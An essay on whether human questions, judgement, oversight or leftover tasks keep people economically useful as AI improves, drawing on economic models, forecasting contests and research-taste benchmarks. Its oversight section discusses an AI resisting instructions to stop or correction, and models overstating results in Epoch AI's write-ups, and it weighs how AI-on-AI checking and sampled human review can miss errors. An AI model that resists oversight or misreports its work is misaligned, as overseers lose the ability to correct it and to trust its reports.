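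Experts often disagree about which idea is better. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes a test in which an AI judge agreed with an individual expert more often than two experts agreed with each other. The AI judge also matched the majority of five experts on 8 of 10 pairs of research reports. Such disagreement among experts makes it hard to show that either people or AI have the better questions, at least until somebody has done the research.

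People may well still be better than AI at finding good questions, as Chandra and colleagues' experience with AI-proposed physics problems suggests. But this is an advantage in ability, and finding good questions is intellectual work, so people would lose it if AI outdid them in every intellectual field.

### Questions that people care about

The claim that only questions people care about are worth answering is different, because no increase in AI's ability could refute it. An AI could count the pebbles on every beach in the world without a mistake, but on this view the count wouldn't be worth making if nobody had any use for it.

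It is probably too strong to say that discoveries are valuable only because people care about them. It would be worth finding out what relieves pain in fish even if no person cared. People also can't always tell in advance what they will care about. Penzias and Wilson were not looking for the Big Bang when they found the radio noise that turned out to be evidence for it. A defender can reply that their discovery was valuable because people came to care about it afterwards.

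Zhong and colleagues scored AI by how closely its proposals matched what people went on to study. This is a reasonable measure if human interest decides which questions are good. But if the aim is to cure a disease, an AI that ignored the fashions of the field might deserve a higher score. To test this possibility, Zhong and colleagues had experts review the proposals without knowing who had written them. The proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, so these particular agents had not found good directions that everyone else had missed, though a better AI might.

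Even if the claim is right, it gives people very little to do. A cancer patient wants to be cured, but has probably never heard of most of the questions in cell biology that must be answered to find a cure. AI that was better at everything would find those questions, put them in order and answer them. The patient would be the reason for the research, but nobody would pay them for that. People could still tell the AI what they care about, but if it were also better at predicting which answers they would value, it might not need to ask very often.

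The position is a little different when people want an answer purely out of curiosity. Someone who longs to know why the universe exists won't be satisfied to hear that an AI has found out, if no person can understand the explanation. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some ideas may be as far beyond people as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch argues that this can't happen, because people are "universal explainers" who can in principle understand anything that any other mind can. The argument in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview goes roughly as follows:

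1. The brain is a universal computer, so it can run any program that another computer can, apart from limits of speed and memory.
2. People can add speed and memory. If somebody builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
3. Special hardware would make no difference. If some part of a brain were necessary for mathematical insight, an artificial device that sent the same signals to the rest of the brain could replace it.
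4. So there is no idea that another mind could grasp and people, with enough help, could not.

The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, doubted that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so easily. He also said that more than a fifth of American adults in one survey could not do basic reading tasks, such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether these people could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch replied that so large a group could not all have defective brains. He said the cause must be what they had learned and wanted to learn, much as somebody from a very different culture would have to absorb a whole way of thinking before studying physics. Patel thought a simpler explanation was that some people are less able, and cited the similar test scores of identical twins who grew up apart.

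A person can also run a program without understanding it. A patient person with a pencil could carry out every step of a program that translates Mandarin without knowing a word of the language. Deutsch's argument also requires that a person could come to understand every explanation, and the universality of computers doesn't by itself establish that.

Even if Deutsch is right, his argument is about what people can eventually understand, not how useful they are. With enough extra memory and time, a desktop computer from 1985 can run any program that a new one can, but no company would choose it for the job. Deutsch also argues that an artificial general intelligence would have the same range as people, including art, science and falling in love. Universality therefore gives people no special talent for asking questions, though it does offer hope that they could understand the answers.

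People might not take the trouble, since by Deutsch's own account they learn only what they want to learn badly enough. In 2025, the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked experts how AI would change human curiosity and the capacity to learn by 2035. Of those experts, 42% expected mostly positive change and 29% expected mostly negative change. Some thought AI would let people pursue questions far outside their training, while others feared that people who could get any answer immediately would stop working things out for themselves.

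## The reply that people have better judgement

Many people who expect AI to find most of the answers think that people will still be better at deciding what to do about them. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) told a conference of AI researchers that now is the best time to build skills that complement AI, along with "agency and taste and judgment".

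Judgement can mean the skill of choosing well or the authority to choose. An experienced football referee may get more decisions right than a new one, but both have the same authority on the pitch. Only the skill can improve a result, and in principle people can test it by seeing how the choices turn out.

### How better predictions can make judgement more valuable

The most exact version of this reply comes from three economists. In the model that Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, proposed, a decision has two inputs. Prediction gives the probability of each situation the decision-maker might be in. Judgement, in a narrower sense than usual, is the work of finding out how good or bad each action would be in each situation. The decision-maker then picks the action *x* with the highest average payoff:

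Σ *p*(*θ*) × *u*(*x*, *θ*)

*θ* stands for a situation, *p*(*θ*) for its probability, and *u*(*x*, *θ*) for the payoff from taking action *x* in it. Σ means adding up over all situations. AI supplies *p*, and a person supplies *u*.

Their example is a bank that has to approve or refuse a card payment that might be fraudulent. Suppose the payment is for $300. If the bank approves it, the bank earns $3 if the customer is honest and loses $300 if the payment is a fraud. If the bank refuses it, a fraud costs nothing, but an honest customer is embarrassed at the till and may take their business elsewhere. Suppose the bank puts the cost of that lost goodwill at $27. If *p* is the probability of fraud, the average payoffs are:

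- approve: 3(1 − *p*) − 300*p*
- refuse: −27(1 − *p*)

Refusing is better when 300*p* is greater than 30(1 − *p*), which means *p* is above 30/330, or about 9%. More generally, the bank should refuse when *p* is above *C*/(*C* + *L*), where *L* is the loss from approving a fraud and *C* is the cost of refusing an honest customer, including the lost $3.

The threshold changes a lot if the bank revises its estimate of how much customers suffer. The last row might apply to a traveller who has no other way to pay for a hotel.

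| Cost of lost goodwill | Total cost of refusing an honest customer (*C*) | Refuse if the chance of fraud is above |
|---|---|---|
| $27 | $30 | 9% |
| $97 | $100 | 25% |
| $897 | $900 | 75% |

If AI predicts a 15% chance of fraud in all three rows, the bank should refuse the payment in the first and approve it in the other two, because the valuations differ.

The same example shows why better prediction can make judgement more valuable. Suppose that before it had AI, the bank knew only that one payment in a thousand was fraudulent. That is far below every threshold, so the bank would approve everything, and nobody would gain by working out how much customers mind a refusal. Once AI can pick out payments with a 15% chance of fraud, that estimate matters. If the true cost of lost goodwill is $97 and the bank thinks it is $27, the bank will refuse these payments and lose an average of $40 on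 each.

However, if AI improved until it could predict with certainty which payments were fraudulent, the valuation would be useless again, because the bank would refuse those payments and approve the rest. With perfect prediction, judgement stays valuable only when somebody can know all the facts and still not know what to do.

Agrawal and his co-authors built a formal model of choices of that kind. Suppose a patient has a growth with two equally likely causes. Leaving it alone is worth 60 points whatever the cause. An operation is worth either 100 points or nothing, depending on the cause and on how much the patient would mind the side effects. Before thinking it through, the patient believes that, whichever the cause, the operation is equally likely to be worth 100 points or nothing.

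| | Without thinking it through | After thinking it through |
|---|---|---|
| Cause unknown | 60 | 70 |
| Cause known | 60 | 80 |

A patient who doesn't think about the decision leaves the growth alone, which is worth 60 points, because the operation is worth only 50 on average. This is true even if an AI has identified the cause. A patient who thinks about both causes, but doesn't know which one is real, finds a quarter of the time that the operation is right for either. The patient then has the operation, which is worth 100, and otherwise waits, for an average of 70. If the AI has identified the cause, the patient finds half the time that the operation is right, and the average is 80. Thinking is therefore worth 10 points without the AI and 20 with it, so the AI complements the patient's judgement.

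Thinking takes time in the model, and Agrawal and colleagues proved that better predictions raise the value of quicker judgement only when judgement is fairly slow. If a patient could easily think through both causes, a diagnosis would spare them half of that work and they would gain less from thinking faster, so better prediction and quicker judgement would be substitutes. If working out the payoffs is so slow that the patient would never bother, a better diagnosis does not change the value of quicker judgement.

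### Whether AI can learn what matters to people

The model leaves judgement to people by assumption. A footnote in the paper reads "we assume that only humans can do judgment", and the paper states elsewhere that finding the payoffs is not a prediction problem. Its reason was that AI had no way to work out what people value, apart from some rudimentary experiments in closed settings. The model therefore shows that people will stay useful only if it is impossible to predict what matters to them from what they say and do.

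This is doubtful even in the bank's case. The bank can look up how many customers closed their accounts after it refused a payment, and ask those who stayed how they felt. An AI with those records could predict the cost of a refusal for each kind of customer, and perhaps for each customer, in the same way it predicts other things.

The bank employee who would otherwise set the figure doesn't feel the customer's embarrassment either, and has to guess at it from the same sort of evidence as the AI. Doctors likewise guess how much a patient would mind a side effect, and editors guess what readers will enjoy. Most professional judgement is about what matters to somebody else. So even if AI could never fully know what customers want, it could still replace the employee by guessing better.

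Agrawal and his co-authors partly anticipated this. They noted that self-driving cars are possible because someone has already worked out what a car should do in most situations, and programmers can write that judgement into the machine. They expected machines to handle common situations this way, and also the most obscure ones, where nobody can do better than a rule of thumb. People would handle the cases in between. But they added that once people were making those decisions regularly, others could study how they did it and program that too.

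Seven years later, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) wrote in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that AI systems able to plan, act and learn for themselves are increasingly taking on the judgement that such models reserve for people. They assumed this as a premise of their own economic model and didn't measure it.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives some evidence of how well AI can predict people's considered preferences. The study asked experienced researchers which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, let them discuss their disagreements, and kept only the answers they felt strongly about, which left 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of these, when guessing would give 50%. The estimated rate of agreement between people was 77%. People were clearly ahead, but nothing suggests that 60% is a limit. The test also counted any disagreement with the researchers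 as an error, so an AI with better judgement than theirs would have lost marks too.

What people do can be a poor guide to what they value. Someone who spends every evening watching short videos may wish they didn't, but an AI that learned only from their viewing would conclude that they wanted more. It would do better if it also asked them the next morning whether they were glad they had watched. The mistake comes from poor evidence, and a human adviser who knew only what this person watched would make it too.

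Predicting what people want is harder when they haven't made up their minds. A woman offered a job abroad may not know whether she cares more about adventure or about living near her parents. An AI that knew her well might correctly forecast that she would go. But if she has no settled preference yet, the forecast doesn't show that going is the better choice by her own values, because she will partly form those values by choosing. Hearing the forecast might also change her decision. The same may be true of a town choosing between a park and new housing.

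These cases have no right answer, so neither an AI nor a human expert can be more skilled at finding one. An AI could still be better at explaining what life abroad would be like. The decision would be left to the woman, and her claim to make it comes from her authority over her own life.

### Smith on reckoning and judgement

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith had a deeper reason for doubting that machines could judge. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, the summary of a talk, he distinguished two kinds of intelligence. Reckoning is the calculating that computers excel at, and for Smith it included everything AI does. Judgement is deliberate, fair-minded thought that suits the situation and is "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". Smith expected AI's reckoning to change the world, but argued that nothing in AI as then conceived came close to judgement. His book *The Promise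 of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the full argument.

One of its examples, which Keer (2022) quoted at length in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, is about a computer copying a file to a memory stick. Just before the copying starts, a trickster swaps the stick for another, and the computer copies the file to the trickster's stick. It was following the description "the stick in the slot", and it can't tell the difference between that description and the particular stick the user meant. By contrast, a person who has to give a letter to Maria wouldn't hand it to a stranger sitting in Maria's chair.

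Smith thought that a system needed a stake in the world to tell this difference. To think about the stick itself, a system must understand that its description of the world could be wrong, and must give way to the world when the two conflict. Smith called this deferring, and argued that a system will really defer only if the difference between right and wrong matters to it. He wrote in his book that existing systems "don't give a damn", a phrase Mitchell quoted in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, a tribute written after Smith's death. Mitchell agreed, and wrote that today's chatbots can talk about their beliefs and desires but have no self for which anything is at stake.

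A programmer could guard against the trickster without making the computer care about anything, by having it note the first stick's serial number and refuse to copy if the number changed. Smith might have replied that the programmer cared, and happened to foresee that trick. No list of precautions covers every trick, so a system to which nothing matters should eventually fail in a situation that nobody planned for. Mitchell compared such situations to a museum in a children's book that claims to contain everything in the world, but has a last door labelled "everything else" that leads outside.

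Put this way, Smith's view is partly a prediction about performance, which experiments can support or undermine. The rest is about what should be called judgement, which matters less to whether people stay useful. Someone choosing between two cancer treatments mainly wants the one that works. If an indifferent machine chose better than a devoted doctor, the doctor's devotion might still comfort the patient, but it wouldn't have improved the choice.

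Caring does not guarantee a good decision either, since loving parents sometimes spoil their children. Smith described judgement as the standard to which human thinking "should aspire", and accepted that people often fall short of it. Keer found the standard hard to pin down, because Smith used "judgement" both for a specific ability to take objects as objects and for ordinary wisdom and prudence. An AI might lack the ability to take objects as objects and still give advice that most people would consider wise.

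### Forecasting contests

Forecasting contests are the longest-running test of one part of judgement, weighing incomplete evidence about what will happen. In the economists' model this is pure prediction, the part they left to AI. But people usually count it as judgement, and the research that first identified superforecasters was called the Good Judgment Project.

People had a clear lead in forecasting until recently. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, recalled writing a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had since changed his mind. On August 20, 2026, an AI called laertes was leading the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, with about 661 points to the best person's 621. The contest ended in September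 with AI systems in the top two places, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026), and no AI had won it before.

Metaculus, the forecasting website behind the cup, also runs a more controlled comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question. That is effectively a tie, since two equally skilled teams would end up at least that far apart about 94% of the time by chance. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

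The best individual forecasters in that comparison were still people. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. The bots' near-tie depended on leaving out the weak bots, since a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question.

The two teams may be level partly because neither can do much better. The Economist's report on the cup, which appeared in Croatian as Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), raised the question of whether prediction has limits that neither people nor AI can cross. If nobody could give better than 60% odds on a close election, the best AI would tie with the best people however clever it became.

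Ordinary forecasts also leave out much of what a decision needs. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judged that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, such as whether the Democrats will win the next election. Alexander lists conditional forecasting, such as estimating how a Democratic win would affect the chance of a stock market crash, as one of the remaining challenges. Anyone choosing between two plans needs to forecast what would happen under each, but only one will be tried, so conditional forecasts are harder to score, whether people or AI make them.

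### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested decisions in AI research, not just forecasts. It divided what researchers call taste into picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, and tested the last two. Its eight new AI research tasks included choosing training data for a language model and making a model resist hostile instructions.

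The person or AI taking the test described an experiment, a separate AI programmer did all the coding and ran it, and the test-taker used the results to choose the next experiment. The aim was always to get the highest score. People and AI models had the same programmer and the same limits of 40 hours of computing on one powerful chip and 120 hours in total.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid the experts to read up on the subject first, but didn't let them use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much computing time the expert and the AI needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours and the AI needed 20, the AI was twice as efficient.

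Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including pay. GPT-4, from 2023, was only 0.03 times as efficient as the experts. Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months. Their final scores, regardless of the time taken, have doubled about every 14.6 months.

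The best experts were still better at deciding whether a result meant anything. They began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated a run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Checking results this way is a basic part of scientific judgement, but the leading models apparently didn't lose the overall comparison for lack of it.

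In this test too, somebody else had decided what mattered, and each task came with a score. The AI never had to work out whether a high score was worth having, which is the part of a decision that Agrawal and his co-authors called judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledged that they hadn't tested the ability to pick problems worth solving.

### Tasks that AI still loses

AI did much worse in other tests in 2026. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI challenged two models to invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently devised and that the models hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method.

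In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two research questions that people had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The original researchers then rejected both results.

These tests were small, and each put the AI at a disadvantage. Epoch AI compared AI with a single human method already known to have worked. Most human researchers trying to invent a training method would probably not match it either. Kirgis and colleagues used only two questions, and their judges already had their own ideas about the answers.

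Still, AI won or drew level where somebody had stated the problem exactly and decided in advance what would count as success. In TasteVal, the AI could also check its progress after every experiment. Forecasting contests don't provide a running score, but AI can learn from plenty of old questions with known answers. By contrast, in the tests by Kirgis and colleagues and by Baig and colleagues, success meant satisfying experienced researchers, and the AI had no score to guide it.

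Epoch AI's test doesn't fit this explanation so well, because the gain from a training method can be measured. The difficulty there seems to have been coming up with something new. TasteVal also suggests that AI has this difficulty. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' final entries by originality, and none contained a major component that was new to the literature. Neither did any of about 1,600 experiments from the most efficient runs, or any of the experts' entries. About 72% of the experts' entries combined published techniques, 20% used an existing recipe, and 8% changed a technique substantially. So TasteVal shows that AI can beat experts without inventing anything, but it can't show that people would have done better if the tasks had required invention.

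Many important decisions at work, such as whom to hire or which product to develop, have no agreed measure of success, and their results may take years to appear. People probably still make these decisions better than AI does. It is hard to be sure, because without an agreed measure it is difficult both to train AI to make them and to show that an experienced manager makes them well.

People may not keep an advantage for long on tasks without a clear score. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated four of their tasks without telling the AI how they would score the results. Claude Opus 5.0 went from 1.12 to 0.54 times as efficient as the experts, who had done the ordinary version. The older Claude Opus 4.5 fell by a similar proportion, from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, both drops could be due to chance. But the newer model was about nine times as efficient as the older one without the scoring information,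 compared with eight times when both had it. On these tasks, at least, AI's judgement improved about as fast when it wasn't told how it would be scored.

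## The reply that people must check and authorise what AI does

Even if AI judged better than any person, it might still need a person's approval before it acted. This reply doesn't require people to be good at deciding. A judge passes sentence even though one of the lawyers in the courtroom may be wiser, a surgeon needs the consent of a patient who knows less medicine, and voters choose the government even though most of them know less about taxation than an economist does.

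### Why knowing best doesn't make someone the boss

The "expert/boss fallacy" is the philosopher David Estlund's name for the step from "I know what should be done" to "I should be in charge". His reply to the expert was "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He wrote this in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan about whether economists should have more say than other voters.

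Estlund accepted that this question sometimes has a good answer, but he held that expertise can justify political authority only if reasonable people in general could accept the claim to expertise. Caplan objected in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us".

Estlund's condition rules out giving economists authority over voters, because reasonable people disagree about which economists to trust, but it might not rule out giving that authority to AI. If an AI had correctly predicted the effects of every budget for 30 years, a reasonable person would find it hard to deny that it knew best about budgets. Estlund could answer that voters also disagree about which effects are worth having, and that meeting his condition wouldn't be enough by itself to justify putting the AI in charge.

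The philosopher Fabienne Peter argued in *Political Authority and Expertise* that expertise can be a basis for legitimate authority. She thought accountability still matters in politics because many political decisions involve complex issues on which nobody has robust enough expertise. A sufficiently good AI could supply that expertise, which would remove this reason for accountability.

Another philosopher, Jason Brennan, agreed that knowing more doesn't entitle anyone to rule. But as Caplan explained in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Brennan also argued that states should not let uninformed and irrational people vote. On this view, incompetence can disqualify someone from holding power over others. If people came to look incompetent beside AI, the argument would count against human voters and judges, but not against the patient, who has power only over her own body.

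People who want a human to check or authorise what AI does usually give one of three reasons: the AI may be wrong or have bad aims, someone must be answerable for the result, or the decision morally belongs to people.

### The risk that AI is wrong or has bad aims

AI companies themselves give the first of these reasons. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) described how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave in *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses in training. They asked Claude to give safety priority over ethics if the two conflict. By safety they meant mainly not undermining legitimate human oversight, for example by resisting an instruction to stop. They explained that training is imperfect, so a model could have harmful values or mistaken beliefs without being aware of it, and people need to be able to notice and correct this.

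Their argument compares four possibilities:

| | The AI accepts oversight | The AI resists oversight |
|---|---|---|
| It has good values | People lose very little | Things may go well, but by luck |
| It has bad values | People can prevent a disaster | The result could be catastrophic |

Nobody can yet reliably tell whether an AI's values are good or bad. Accepting human oversight does little harm if the AI's values are good, and may prevent a disaster if they are bad.

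This argument could hold even if AI thinks better than people. Askell and colleagues asked Claude to be cautious about acting alone, but "not because Claude's reasoning is inherently worse than a human's". Claude often lacks context, can't always consult others, may be the target of deception, and could repeat the same mistake across many conversations. Becoming more capable than people would not by itself solve these problems. It could make oversight more important, because a more capable AI with bad values could do more damage.

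However, the argument is about current models. *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's summary of the constitution, says the company puts safety first because today's models can make mistakes or have flawed values, not because safety ultimately matters more than ethics. Askell and colleagues expected the restrictions to loosen as researchers get better at giving AI the intended aims and understanding its inner workings, and they committed to giving Claude more autonomy as trust increases. So the stated reason for oversight would no longer apply if people could verify that an AI's values were good. It is less clear who would decide that they had done so. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by thezvi, points out that the constitution doesn't specify who must approve changes to it.

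That point has not arrived. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of action that Claude should not have taken, though the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

Oversight in this sense also takes much less human work than checking everything an AI produces. A railway needs someone who can stop the trains, but that person doesn't have to approve each journey.

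### Somebody to answer for the result

If an AI misreads a scan and the patient dies, the family will want somebody to explain what happened, pay compensation and perhaps lose a medical licence. An AI has no savings or licence to lose, but a doctor who signs the report has both, so the family can hold the doctor responsible.

But a company can pay compensation too, even if no employee has looked at the scan, and an insurer can set the premium from the AI's record of mistakes. Catalini and colleagues expect a large business in what they call "Liability-as-a-Service", in which firms guarantee AI's work and pay when it goes wrong. They expect the best-paid experts to gather in a few firms rich enough to bear the risk. Clients pay such experts partly for their willingness to be responsible for years afterwards, so the fee may be high even if the inspection is short.

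A company can't go to prison or feel ashamed, so there may be good reasons to hold a named person responsible as well. But it would be unfair to blame a doctor who had to sign 500 AI reports a day and could not have found the mistake, because people should be held responsible for a decision only if they had a real chance to make it differently. A law that requires a responsible person therefore has to give that person time, information and the power to refuse. Otherwise it gives the patient's family someone to blame but doesn't protect later patients.

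### Decisions that belong to people

The economist Daniel Susskind uses the term "moral limits" for tasks that people believe a human ought to perform, however well a machine could do them. Sentencing a criminal and firing a weapon are common examples. Such a belief is stronger than a preference. Someone who prefers a human waiter doesn't usually think a robot waiter wrongs the customers, but many people would think a robot judge wronged the defendant.

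People might think that a human being should make decisions about punishment, perhaps because a machine can only imitate moral judgement or because only a person can be morally responsible for a punishment. Some philosophers also see a kind of solidarity in one person's judgement of another, because both are human beings who can reason about right and wrong. Susskind's examples of tasks that may call for human moral judgement include the much larger one of making a general AI's aims fit human values, which most people assume human beings ought to do.

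Susskind observed that such limits are secure only if they don't depend at all on results. Suppose human judges convict 20 of every 1,000 innocent defendants, and an AI would convict one. Keeping human judges then means convicting 19 more innocent people. Anyone who gives some weight to results will accept the AI at some level of accuracy. Someone who gives them no weight can keep insisting on a human judge, but will have to justify that choice to the 19 people wrongly convicted because of it.

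One compromise is for the AI to recommend a verdict and a human judge to deliver it. If the judge often departs from the recommendation, many of the wrongful convictions will come back, and if the judge never does, the role is ceremonial. A ceremonial role can still be worth having, since few people think a machine might as well replace the registrar at a wedding, even though the registrar doesn't choose the couple.

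A patient's role in consenting to treatment is more secure than a human judge's role. Operating on a patient who has refused wrongs her, even if the operation succeeds and she would have died without it. More accurate AI would give her a better reason to consent without giving anyone else the right to consent for her.

### The cost of checking

The patient can consent without inspecting the surgeon's work. People who are supposed to catch an AI's mistakes need to inspect its work, which takes time. Catalini and colleagues built their economic model around this limit. They set the total amount of human time at 1 and divided it, in the simpler version of the model, among three activities:

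*T*(measurable work) + *T*(steering and checking AI) + *T*(practice) ≤ 1

Measurable work is work whose results somebody can score, and AI can take it over. The model ranks tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate, and gives each task *i* two costs:

- cost of automating = *i*/*K*
- cost of checking = *w* × *t*/*S*

*K* stands for the computing power and knowledge available to AI, *w* for the wage, *t* for the time before anyone can tell whether the work was good, and *S* for the checker's experience. The delay *t* may be milliseconds for a programming error and years for an investment. Companies automate a task when doing so costs less than the wage. They can afford to check it when checking costs less than a budget *B*.

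Automating becomes cheaper as *K* grows, but the cost of checking doesn't depend on *K*. If the wage is 100, experience is 10 and the budget is 50, people can afford to check any task with a delay of less than 5, however much computing power AI has.

It can also fall, because people gain experience by doing the work they will later check, and AI takes that work away from beginners. Unless they practise another way, the next generation of checkers will know less. If experience fell from 10 to 5, people could afford to check only tasks with a delay of less than 2.5. Corrections by today's experts add to the problem, because they become training data that makes more of the work cheap to automate.

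Catalini and colleagues defined the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that AI can do affordably minus the share that people can afford to check. If these shares are 60% and 50%, the gap is 10 percentage points. If AI became able to do every task affordably, while people lost experience and could afford to check only 25%, the gap would be 75 points.

The same problem appears in a single office when AI agents simply produce more. Suppose an employee has 40 hours a week to check reports, and each takes an hour. The agents write 40 reports a week, and one in 20 contains a serious error, which the employee always finds. Then the agents' output grows to 400 reports a week.

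| | Reports per week | Reports checked | Serious errors | Errors caught, on average | Errors missed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 40 | 40 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Ten times the output | 400 | 40 | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Ten times the output and a tenth of the error rate | 400 | 40 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

To check everything, the office would need ten employees or a way to check a report in six minutes. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to check samples instead. If 20 of the 400 reports are bad, a random sample of 40 has about an 88% chance of including at least one of them, so the employee would probably find a problem. If only two are bad, the chance is 19%. As the agents improve, the employee will go for weeks without finding a bad report, and the manager may start to doubt that the checking is worth the employee's salary.

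The model predicts that when checking is too expensive, many companies will use AI unchecked rather than hire enough checkers, because other people bear much of the harm if something goes wrong. So checking could be the scarcest and most valuable kind of work for society and still employ few people. Strict liability or compulsory insurance would give companies more reason to check.

The model also depends on people doing the checking. Catalini and colleagues warned that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because both may have the same blind spots. If two AI systems each miss one error in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, only one error in 100 gets past both, but if they miss the same errors, the second system adds nothing. This is a serious danger, but Catalini and colleagues assumed that the overlap would be large and didn't measure it. Human checkers who studied the same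 textbooks can also share blind spots.

Checking also may not last as a role for people. In the model by Catalini and colleagues, people check only what nobody has yet learned to measure. Once a check becomes measurable, it counts as ordinary work that AI can do. Nothing in the model guarantees that much checking will remain for people. Relying on it to keep people useful resembles the "god of the gaps" defence that Klowden and Tao warned against.

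### Checking work beyond one's own ability

More time won't help a checker who can't tell good work from bad. For some tasks this isn't a problem, because checking is far easier than doing. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to give 8,051 could take a while with a pencil. Checking that 83 × 97 equals 8,051 takes less than a minute, even if the answer came from a machine far better at arithmetic. Catalini and colleagues call this easy verification, and note that people can use such answers safely without understanding how the AI found them. But the easiest checks are often the easiest to automate, as with mathematical proofs that a computer can check line by line.

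Checking can also be as hard as doing the work. A junior lawyer can easily confirm that every case cited in an AI's legal memo exists, but may have to redo the research to notice that the memo leaves out the case that would have won the dispute. With other work, nobody can check the result in time. Catalini and colleagues gave the example of thalidomide, a drug that chemists could make before biologists could check its long-term side effects. A pension plan may look sound for decades before it fails.

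Experts also make mistakes when they check an AI's work. Physicists at first thought that some of GPT-6 Astra's correct answers were wrong. They had the time and skill to find their own errors, and the problems had definite answers. A checker without those advantages might have overruled the AI.

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 99% of the time, a human checker is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 10,000 questions, they will disagree about 1,080 times on average. The AI will be right in 990 of those cases and the person in 90. A checker who overruled the AI at every disagreement would correct 90 errors and introduce 990. If the checker cannot tell the 90 cases from the 990, they get the best results by approving everything, which makes the check a formality.

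The disagreements could still show which answers may be worth checking again, since a disputed answer is wrong about one time in 12, compared with one in 100 for all the AI's answers. But a second AI that was also 99% accurate, and whose mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, would catch errors better. It would flag 99 of the 100 errors and raise only 99 false alarms. People would remain useful as checkers if they noticed errors that all the AI systems missed. Experiments on people who work with stronger machines could test whether they do.

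Checkers who approve almost everything may also stop paying attention. Catalini and colleagues cited an economic model by Susan Athey and others in which workers put less effort into finding things out when an AI usually makes the decision. An organisation can then do better by leaving the decision to a person, even if the AI predicts more accurately. This works only while the person can find out something that the AI doesn't know.

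### Jobs, signatures and rights

Checking AI's work could keep many people busy for now, because much of it contains errors that a competent person can find. These jobs will disappear as AI makes fewer mistakes, as companies automate the checks, or as the work becomes too difficult for people to assess. People may still need the power to stop or retrain an AI after that, because an AI can become more capable without becoming more trustworthy, but a fairly small staff could exercise that power.

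Somebody must answer for the result, which creates a legal role that lasts as long as the law requires a named person. The number of people employed in that role also depends on the law. If signing a document takes one minute, one person can sign 2,400 in a 40-hour week. If the law requires an hour's reading before each signature, reading and signing the same documents in a week takes about 60 people.

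People who believe that some decisions belong to them could keep the right to make those decisions for as long as they want it and can enforce it. Almost everyone would use that right at some time, as a voter or a patient, but usually for a few hours a year and without pay. Judges earn a living from their authority, but no country needs more than a small fraction of its people to be judges.

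## The reply that AI will always need people for some part of the work

Even where no rule requires a person, AI might do most of a job and still be unable to finish it. Software might design a perfect kitchen, for example, but somebody would still have to fit the cupboards. If AI always leaves some part of the work undone, people can improve the result by doing that part, and earn a wage for it. Economists have shown that even a small remaining part can be worth a lot.

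### A chain of ten steps

In many jobs, good work on one step is wasted if another step fails. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the examples of a cook who follows most of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat. The standard model of such work comes from Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). The name refers to the rubber seals that failed in cold weather and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, although thousands of other components worked.

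Suppose a product takes *n* steps, and *q* is the chance that a worker does a given step properly. If one failure makes the product worthless, the average output, leaving out machinery, is:

*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ × *nB*

*B* is the output per worker when nothing goes wrong. Because the chances multiply, a firm can't make up for poor work with more of it, for example by replacing one good chef with two mediocre ones.

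Suppose a product takes ten steps and a person does the tenth. The table gives the chance that all ten succeed.

| Reliability of the other nine steps | Tenth step at 0.8 | Tenth step at 0.9 | Tenth step at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.121 | 0.133 |
| 0.99 | 0.731 | 0.822 | 0.904 |

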